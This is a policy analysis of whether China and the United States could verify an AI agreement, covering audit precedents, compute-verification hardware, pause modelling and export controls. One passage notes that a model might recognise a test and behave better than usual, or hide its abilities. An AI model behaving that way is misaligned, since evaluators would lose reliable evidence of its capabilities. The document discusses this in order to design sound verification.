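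The United States ended reciprocity in climate reporting when it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. China remains in the agreement's reporting system, which no longer includes the country that insisted most on transparency in 2009.

### The inquiry into the origins of Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to find out how the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan in 2019, after its member states, including China, asked for an inquiry in May 2020. China did not admit the international team until January 2021. The team spent four weeks in Wuhan, two of them in quarantine. Seventeen foreign and 17 Chinese experts carried out the inquiry.

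China shared some valuable information. A Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let other countries start work on tests and vaccines at once. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. In Wuhan, Chinese researchers gave the visitors summaries of 174 early cases, arranged interviews, and took them to hospitals, markets and, for a few hours, the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

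The foreign experts asked for the original records of the 174 patients, without names, so that they could look for links between the cases. China refused. Chinese researchers said they had searched about 76,000 hospital records from October and November 2019 and found 92 patients with similar symptoms, none of whom turned out to have had Covid-19. The foreign experts could not repeat the search. The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data and that all explanations needed further study.

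That July, Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories. China's vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan within a week, saying it showed "arrogance towards science". Foreigners learned of genetic data from the Wuhan market only in 2023, after Chinese scientists uploaded it to a shared database. The data soon disappeared from the database. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that China had still not supplied hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in the markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. Beijing maintains that it shared everything relevant and that investigators should look in other countries, including the United States.

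Optimists cannot easily dismiss this case. Like the weapons inspectors that China has admitted, the WHO team came from an international agency, visited civilian sites and did not threaten China's relative strength. Finding the origin of a pandemic would help China as much as anyone. China also had a legal duty to share information, because the International Health Regulations require a state to keep giving the WHO "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information about a health emergency it has reported.

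The inquiry into COVID-19's origins could have concluded that Chinese officials or scientists were responsible for millions of deaths, whereas routine inspections of a chemical plant rarely threaten anyone so powerful. President Trump made cooperation harder by blaming China for the "China virus" and beginning to withdraw the United States from the WHO. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China put heavy duties on Australian barley the next month and later restricted several other Australian exports.

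Jiang Tianjiao thinks progress on AI governance might need an accident or crisis, but the Covid-19 inquiry suggests that the effect would depend largely on where the accident happened. An American accident might make Beijing keener on checks, but after a Chinese one, leaders might want stricter rules at home while keeping foreigners away from the evidence. A government using a channel for reporting AI incidents might likewise warn others promptly, then withhold the details they needed to protect themselves.

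### Does the threat of losing a market work?

| Case | Price of refusing | Equal duties | Where outsiders work | What they could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Removal from American exchanges | Formally | Hong Kong, later also Shanghai | Poor auditing and some business secrets | Access since 2022 |
| End-use checks | Blacklisting of the buyer | No, though China now claims similar powers | The buyer's premises | Diversion of goods to the military | Visits increased in 2022 |
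| Climate reports | Very little | Mostly, with leeway for developing countries | Mainly on paper | Errors in national figures | Regular reports, mild review |
| Covid-19 inquiry | Criticism abroad | Formally, but the inquiry centred on China | Wuhan | Blame for a pandemic | One joint visit, then refusal |

China gave foreigners the most access in the two cases where its companies would have lost a market if it refused. The PCAOB said that its access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The timing supports this, since China had resisted for a decade but signed within nine months of the first finding of obstruction. It also accepted terms it had rejected before, under which the Americans no longer had to wait for Chinese officials to review the papers.

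By 2022, however, China's property market was also in trouble and its technology shares had collapsed. In March of that year, Vice Premier Liu He promised to support the markets and said talks with American regulators were making progress. A stronger Chinese economy might have let Beijing hold out longer. The audits and end-use checks were also narrow and technical, so their low political sensitivity might explain the results just as well as the threats do.

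Faced with a large trade threat over Xinjiang, an extremely sensitive subject, China has accepted the loss of trade rather than open the region to independent labour inspections. Since June 2022 the United States has barred goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless importers can prove that they were made without forced labour. Independent inspections would be the obvious way to prove this, but several international auditing companies had already stopped inspecting factories there in 2020 because they could not work freely.

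A government in this position can compare, for each company or site, the harm from foreign inspection with the harm from losing the market. It will admit inspectors only where losing the market would be worse. The departure of PetroChina and Sinopec just before the audit agreement fits this pattern, as does the refusal over Xinjiang. A threat of exclusion can therefore be very effective overall and still not open the places that inspectors most want to see.

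Threatening to deny market access would have serious limits as a way to make Chinese AI developers accept audits. DeepSeek's concessions in South Korea suggest that many Chinese companies would accept an audit in exchange for access to a foreign market, but they could keep their most capable or most dangerous models in China. The threat would also be weak against developers that earn most of their money in China, and the United States has less left to threaten to withhold because it already restricts chip sales.

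### Why a model is harder to show than a set of accounts

Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models, is also listed in New York. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Alibaba's audit was among the first that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, had chosen to inspect. American inspectors can therefore read papers about the finances of a leading Chinese AI developer, which might include what it paid for chips. This has not helped them gain access to its unreleased models.

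A company's accounts describe the previous year and lose much of their commercial value within months, whereas a new model is most valuable before its release, when an auditor would want to test it. The PCAOB also took copies of documents back to the United States, and an inspector who copied a model's weights would have a working copy of the model. Beijing may regard a model that can find flaws in software as a weapon, and would then treat an inspection of it more like an arms inspection than a financial audit.

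The auditors in Hong Kong also followed professional standards that both countries understood, so an inspector could say fairly precisely how an auditor had fallen short of them. No such standards exist for judging whether a frontier model is safe. An American inspector would therefore have more room to ask for extra material, and a Chinese official would find it harder to tell a necessary request from an attempt to learn how the model worked.

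Chinese technology companies are already wary of American officials. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but could not get meetings with some of the leading companies. 王 (2026) points out in *The Uninvited Inspectors*, an article on a state news site, that the commission had called for tighter export controls the year before. The commission has no power to inspect anyone, so companies risked nothing by declining. But the article's title suggests how easily state media could present a real AI inspector as an agent of sanctions.

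The audit agreement offers a way around some of these difficulties. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms and doesn't audit Chinese companies itself, a distinction that the CSRC emphasised when it defended the deal. Under a similar AI agreement, a Chinese testing body would test a Chinese model, and foreign inspectors would choose some of the completed tests, read the records and question the staff. The inspectors could find careless work, as the PCAOB did in seven of the eight audits it reviewed in Hong Kong, and they wouldn't need access to the model's weights. China would first need an independent testing body, which it still seems to lack, and the inspectors would need proof that this body had tested the right model.

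## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A Chinese testing body could examine a model without giving foreign inspectors access to its weights, but the inspectors would still want proof that it had tested the right model. The agreement between the two governments would determine what else the inspectors needed to know. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a developer produced its declared models in the way it says, that those models pass the required tests, that the declared data centres did no other large computing jobs, and that nobody is running a large data centre in secret.

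An agreement to exchange warnings requires almost none of this. A halt requires all of it.

| Agreement | What the verifier has to know | Access it needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Whether a warning is genuine | Enough detail to act on | Incidents that the other government keeps quiet |
| Agreed tests before release | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether the tests were sound | The model on a secure computer, or a trusted tester's records | Models that a company uses only internally |
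| Cap on training size | How much computing each large training run used | Records from every large data centre, and a count of chips | Training on undeclared chips |
| Halt | Whether anyone is training beyond a low limit or looking for better methods | The same records, plus small sites and interviews with researchers | Research that needs few chips |

A government can often check a warning by itself. If China reported that a model had found a flaw in widely used software, American engineers could look for the flaw. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate the chance that the recipient will misuse the knowledge. But they say states cannot now verify a joint system for detecting and stopping emergencies inside data centres, and may or may not be able to after five years of serious effort.

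At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a full draft of an agreement for a halt. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training it again would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

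### Checking a declared data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 such chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to check what the chips did while keeping the operator's data inside the building. It works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and check the wiring.
2. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving each group of machines. For each batch of data they compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
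3. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The operator keeps the data and a list of what each batch was, such as one model's answer to one customer's question.
4. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre.
5. Computers in the room confirm that the data match the fingerprints. They then run the job again to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer.
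6. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the records passed.

The method works because the operator must commit itself before it knows which records the verifier will choose. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could also add the taps to existing sites, either at the boundary with the outside world or between machines inside.

If a fraction f of the records is false, and every false record fails when the computers rerun it, n random checks catch at least one with probability

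1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the verifier would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%. These figures barely depend on the total number of records, so a verifier can check millions of jobs by rerunning a few thousand.

Whether 1% matters depends on the agreement, and a high cap needs much less checking than a halt. If each record stands for the same amount of work, 1% of this data centre could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, more than three times MIRI's upper limit. To reach a cap of 10²⁶ in that time, the company would have to falsify the records for about 29% of the work, and ten random checks would have a 97% chance of catching that.

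Honest records can also fail a check. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that running a language model twice on the same input often gives different results because of harmless numerical noise. If one honest record in 1,000 failed for this reason, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Their method reduces false alarms by comparing the recorded output, piece by piece, with what a trusted copy of the model predicts. Cankaya says the two governments also need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and cites the false certainty about Iraq's weapons as a warning against reading too much into ambiguous technical evidence.

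### Accounting for all the computing

Rerunning jobs shows whether the declared records are true, but the operator may have left some jobs off the list. To check for missing jobs, a verifier can use compute accounting, which subtracts the declared work from the amount the chips could have done. In 100 days, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the declared jobs account for 90% of that, the remaining 10% is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for dozens of training runs at MIRI's upper limit. The operator might say that the chips were idle for that share of the time, and this could be true.

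Busy chips use more electricity than idle ones, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone are weak evidence against an operator who is trying to cheat. They used measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing the readings could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machines' declared capacity, so the readings ruled out practically nothing. The figure fell to 5.9% when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under the conditions it had observed and the operator faced other restrictions. In a 100,000-chip data centre, an operator could still hide the work of up to 5,900 chips.

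A verifier could also limit what the machines can do, so that it has less to check. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a data centre divided into groups of about 72 chips, with each group's connection to the rest restricted. This would hinder training a large model across groups, which requires exchanging enormous amounts of data, but still allow the machines to answer customers' questions, which requires fairly little. The questions would go to groups at random, making it hard for the groups to cooperate on a hidden job.

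Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. The verifier would not need to see the weights or any customer's data. But the estimate comes from an analysis by one of Anthropic's Claude models, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it. If the connections had to be ten times faster, that multiple would fall to 35. The design also gives weaker protection against smaller models and new training methods, and developers would have to move web searches and other tools outside the restricted groups.

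### Trusting the checking device

Both sides have reason to distrust the computers in the sealed room. The verifier's computers have to run the operator's model, so the operator will worry that they might record it. If the operator supplied the computers, the verifier would worry that they might report a pass regardless of the actual result. Inspecting the chips wouldn't settle either worry, because a manufacturer can hide a flaw that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on the same problem for three decades, and a review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Beijing, already suspicious of American chips, would be unlikely to accept Washington's assurance that they were secure.

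Cankaya proposes avoiding any chip that both sides have to trust. Each government would put its own computer in the room, both would check the same data, and no result would leave unless they agreed. Glass fibre splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier's computer sent out. The operator could also relay these messages through its own equipment to remove hidden signals, and the verifier would get a copy back to check that the operator had not altered them. The two sides would only have to inspect simple parts, such as the fibres and one-way links, and either could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

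Some information might still leak. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years, but sending a page of notes on how the developer trained it would take about 16 seconds. Such a system can therefore protect weights much better than ideas. That matters especially to American companies. Anthropic, for example, withheld its models' designs even from evaluators it had chosen.

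Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have verified, possibly in a neutral place, where computers would check records without revealing them. The centre would serve many sites, so governments would have fewer machines to secure. But operators would have to send it confidential data, whereas Cankaya's design keeps that data in the operator's building. A Chinese company would probably find a room on its own premises easier to accept.

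Building the equipment together would help in either case, because engineers from both countries would know the design and could look for weaknesses before anyone relied on it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping progress on arms control. Dong's request for jointly designed checks therefore has a technical as well as a political justification.

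A shared design does not prove that a particular device follows it. To check this, the two sides could make several copies, choose one at random to install, and take others apart. They would not need to do this for very simple devices. If a device only limits traffic, for example, each government could make its own version and the two could be installed one behind the other, so that the stricter limit would apply.

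### The first pilots

Two companies are testing parts of these systems. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, describes both efforts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen's method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Such a system might support a claim that the chips only answered questions and did no training, or that the model in use had passed agreed tests. So far, Amodo has published results on individual components.

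Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested one component, the device that fingerprints traffic, on a link carrying 400 gigabits per second, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. An ordinary server could fingerprint everything when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, which Amodo considers realistic, but it could not keep up with the smallest packets. The set-up would also need roughly one server per link, which would take up a lot of space, and the newest links are four times as fast as the one tested.

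Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to stop an operator from carrying hidden work over from one period to the next. The verifier has the operator fill a machine's memory with numbers generated from a secret starting value, then asks for some of them at random. The operator has too little time to recalculate the numbers, so it can answer only if it stored them all, which leaves no room for anything else. From tests on smaller machines, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of a newer Nvidia system would take 43 minutes. Including the disks could take over 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply when a machine writes to them continuously. A data centre could avoid most of that delay by keeping its disks separate from the chips.

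Amodo also supplies equipment to other researchers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for example, uses Amodo's sensors to measure the electric current feeding a single H200, which shows the chip's activity in more detail than a building-wide meter would.

*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test that Lucid Computing is setting up in a European research institute that runs real jobs for domestic users. The company will fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each and test claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. Its targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips.

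The institute's specialists will attack the system. Lucid Computing will not see their plan beforehand, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The project should take 18 months, and no results have been reported yet. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Lucid doesn't yet know how to scale the system from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and its equipment cannot detect computing at undeclared sites.

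An earlier status report by Amodo, which Lucid summarises, found good progress on the algorithms for checking declared work but much less on turning them into a working system. It rated the security of the computers that rerun jobs, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Nobody had begun to test a complete rerunning system by attacking it. Such a test would be more useful than a demonstration in which everyone cooperates, because a government that wanted to cheat would have years to practise on copies of the equipment.

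### Testing what a model does

A verifier could know exactly which model ran on which chips and still not know whether the model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an international test has to use the right model, protect both sides' secrets and measure what it is supposed to measure. They consider the last of these the least developed.

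Fingerprints could solve the first problem. A testing body could record the fingerprint of a model's weights, and a verifier could later check that the company is serving customers with the same weights. This would give foreign inspectors the proof they would need under an AI version of the PCAOB agreement. The fingerprint would also have to cover the software around the model, since new tools or instructions can let the same weights do much more.

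In a test, the developer wants to protect its weights and the tester wants to hide its questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. Harack and colleagues recommend open equipment and secret test questions. Some AI chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden from both. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

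A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do, as TC260 warns. If a model refused 300 questions about making weapons because it noticed the test, those refusals would be almost no evidence of how it would respond to a customer.

Testers can make this less likely by using questions taken from real conversations. They can also retrain a copy of the model on the dangerous task to bring out any hidden ability, though this requires access to the weights. Computers in the sealed room could also compare the model's answers in tests with its answers in the randomly chosen records of ordinary use. They would have to read customers' conversations, and customers might object even if no person saw them. None of these methods proves that a model has no hidden abilities.

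An agreement can still set a test and a maximum score, which inspectors can check. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfectly verifying compliance with such a rule would not show that it makes anyone safer.

### Undeclared sites and better algorithms

Equipment in a declared data centre cannot reveal a secret one. Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each. The chips would draw about 40 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. An intelligence agency would have a fair chance of noticing a site of that size, or noticing that 29,000 chips had gone missing.

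Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a developer could spread training over several sites. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but they would also have to find those that companies already own. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think voluntary declarations would fail because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

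Better algorithms make the search harder every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold. This is how many chips a secret project would need to match what 29,000 could train at the start:

| Time since the start | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
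|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
| One year | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| Two years | 3,200 | 800 |
| Three years | 1,100 | 130 |

At the sixfold rate, the project would need only about 7 megawatts after a year, no more than many factories use. After two years it would be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, which are meant for jobs using thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train a model across many small sites with little loss. They still think verification is possible, but inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

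Both estimates of efficiency come from years in which companies were racing and sharing many of their methods. Progress might slow under a halt, particularly if researchers could not test new ideas on large machines. But even the lower rate would soon weaken a fixed limit. After about four years at that rate, a training run below MIRI's monitoring limit of 10²² could match one that needs 10²⁴ today. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half.

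That is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, although they admit restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. This ban would probably be harder for China or the United States to accept than a count of chips. Ideas leave much less evidence than data centres, and inspectors would need to ask researchers about the methods that companies most want to protect.

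Choosing a limit is already difficult. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap at that level would not have stopped them. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had usually been too high, so a foreign government would need the training records, rather than outside estimates, to tell whether a company had kept to a cap.

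These changes would weaken a testing rule less than they would weaken a halt. Under a testing rule, companies can keep developing models openly, so a secret copy of last year's best model gives its owner little advantage. Under a halt, the best declared models stop improving, and a secret project can catch up with them and pass them.

### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how long two rivals could keep such a pause going. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and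 restart its own programme.

Suppose inspections would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of discovery within w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). To deter the follower, the rate has to satisfy

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

Gan sets what a country gets from cooperating (C) at 2.5, from cheating undetected (T) at 3.2 and from an open race (R) at 1.0. These values make ξ about 0.38. The shorter the time w, the more inspection the agreement needs.

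Inspections also cost money, and neither country will spend more on them than it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's figures, this limits m to about 0.056 a month. Inspections at that rate can deter cheating only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, and the leader has less time than that after 18.9 months of pause. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research, and could verify this, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make an agreement impossible from the start.

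The months are illustrative, because Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating without evidence for them and took the speed of AI progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, even though in this example the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The more general result is more persuasive. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a level of inspection that was adequate at the start may become inadequate.

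Two features of the model should make governments more cautious. At the minimum level of inspection, a secret project has only a 32% chance of being discovered in time. This deters the follower in the model because it would gain only slightly more by cheating than by cooperating, but a defence ministry might not accept a 68% chance that cheating would succeed. Gan also counts only the financial cost of inspections and omits Coe and Vaynman's main concern, the damage from what inspectors learn. Including that damage would shorten the agreement or rule it out. Cheaper equipment that reveals less would reduce both the expense and the damage.

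### What governments could use now

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors do not have to wait for new equipment. They could work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, examine the machines and question employees, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. A large training run would then be very hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart similarly find that closer physical access can often replace missing technology.

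This is probably right about declared sites, but checking them would require China and the United States to give each other's inspectors the kind of access they are most likely to refuse. The methods that would protect secrets better are less ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that most hardware-based checks well suited to a treaty still need research or remain speculative, while those that governments could use today would do little for one.

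| Check | Readiness | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published models | In use | Nothing the developer has not released |
| Observing agreed tests before release | Possible now if the developer cooperates | Some abilities of an unreleased model |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now | Location and size of data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now, but unreliable if staff are loyal or afraid | Potentially anything the staff know |
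| Limiting traffic between machines | Designed from standard parts, not yet built | Very little |
| Fingerprinting traffic and rerunning samples | Components in trials | Little, if the sealed room is secure |
| Checks built into AI chips | Years away | Little, if both sides trust the manufacturer |
| Proving that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities | No known method | Depends on the method |

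A government that wanted to limit training quickly might combine several partial checks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how good those checks would have to be to prevent much training in data centres that are supposed to be answering questions. A verifier would have to account for more than 95% of the computing, wipe the machines' memory every few minutes, or rerun outputs so reliably that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden messages. Any one of these might be enough, but the author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them. Amodo's 43 minutes is still too slow for the second, and the 5.9% that Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out, even under favourable conditions, is slightly more than the 5% the first allows.

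Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work might be enough to make rules on data centres verifiable, but present efforts are much smaller than that. In July 2026 leading figures at the main AI developers asked the American government to support verification tools, according to Amodo Design. If governments don't fund these tools until they want a halt, they will have to choose between giving inspectors very broad access and accepting an agreement they cannot properly check. They could start sooner with a rule on tests before release, since observers could watch the tests now and add fingerprints and random reruns as the equipment improves.

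## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that a verifier would have to count, and Washington has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. These export controls could help an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in return for verification. They could also convince Beijing that safety is a pretext for holding China back.

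### The controls in December 2026

Washington has loosened and tightened its rules several times. In December 2025 Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, called the decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". Since 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that American customers have enough chips, arrange for a third party in the United States to test the goods, and guard against misuse through remote access.

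Until November, a Chinese company could also rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a new rule, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The rule took effect four days later.

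A supplier now needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek's R1 took to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them about ten years.

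A company cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers there.

Congress may soon go further. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and that it includes three export control acts. Both chambers still had to vote, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the acts within days.

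| Measure | Main effect | Position |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule | Case-by-case licences for sales to China | In force since January 2026 |
| Remote access rule | Licences for chips that Chinese companies will rent on a large scale | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Lets Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries | In the defence bill |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China | In the defence bill |
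| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track their AI chips abroad | In the defence bill |

The AI Overwatch Act passed a House committee 42 to 2 in January, although the White House's AI adviser had criticised it, Lawfare reports. A July version would also have banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to countries such as China for 18 months, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

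Enforcement has been patchy. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have obtained Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a worldwide licensing rule it had inherited. A year later, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are. On 23 November, BIS blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other firms in the region.

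### How large the gap is

Estimates of America's computing power range from about six to about nine times China's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses the higher figure for the two countries as a whole, but puts a leading American laboratory's computing power at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares all the AI computing installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use. It projects the gap under a looser policy, in which Chinese companies would rent American chips through large American cloud companies, and a tighter one, in which Washington would end H200 sales and enforce its rules on smuggling and remote access.

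| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China makes many chips | In 2030, if it makes few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Tighter | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Rhodium expects something in between, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to either policy. But even in Rhodium's best case for China, the United States would have three times as much computing power in 2030. A Chinese government unwilling to stay second permanently could not catch up through looser American rules alone.

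### Chips as a bargaining tool

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein want Washington to use this advantage to get an agreement. They expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Cutting off China's access to chips is the most obvious form of throttling.

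A rough calculation shows what such a threat needs in order to work. Let v be the value to Beijing of access to American chips, and s the secrecy and freedom it would give up by accepting checks. Beijing believes that Washington will supply the chips with probability q if it accepts, and will cut them off with probability r if it refuses. Accepting is then worth qv − s and refusing is worth (1 − r)v, so Beijing does better by accepting if

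(q + r − 1)v > s

Suppose access to US chips is worth v to Beijing. If Beijing sees a 90% chance of getting the chips with a deal and a 10% chance without one, Washington's offer is worth up to 0.8v in concessions. If Beijing thinks there is only a 20% chance that Washington would keep its side of the bargain, and still a 10% chance of getting the chips without a deal, the offer is worth at most 0.1v. The threat to withhold chips then gives Washington little leverage, because Beijing expects to lose them anyway.

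Washington's past threats over company audits were credible in that the law specified both what would trigger a delisting and what would prevent one. The 2022 rule on end-use checks also set clear deadlines. But for the chip controls, no American rule specifies what China would have to disclose, or whom it would have to let in, to get a restriction lifted.

The defence bill would probably make the threat to restrict chip sales more believable and the promise to allow them less believable. If Congress bans Blackwell sales, the president cannot offer them to Xi Jinping while the ban lasts. An 18-month ban would at least allow a deal that took effect when the ban expired, and Congress could write conditions for ending it earlier into the law, much as it did for audits.

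Controls may do more to win American consent than Chinese consent. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Parrack thinks the American lead in computing power already gives the United States room to slow down. By his estimate, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese rival would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore match the rival's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

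If China and the United States agreed to limit AI research to the same speed, the United States would still have about nine times as much computing power for running AI throughout its economy and armed forces. Export controls therefore make such a deal look worse to China, even though they reassure the United States about it. A rule on testing models before release would largely avoid this problem.

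### Why controls might make China refuse

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate about slowing AI wanted to contain China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling someone at a meeting in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

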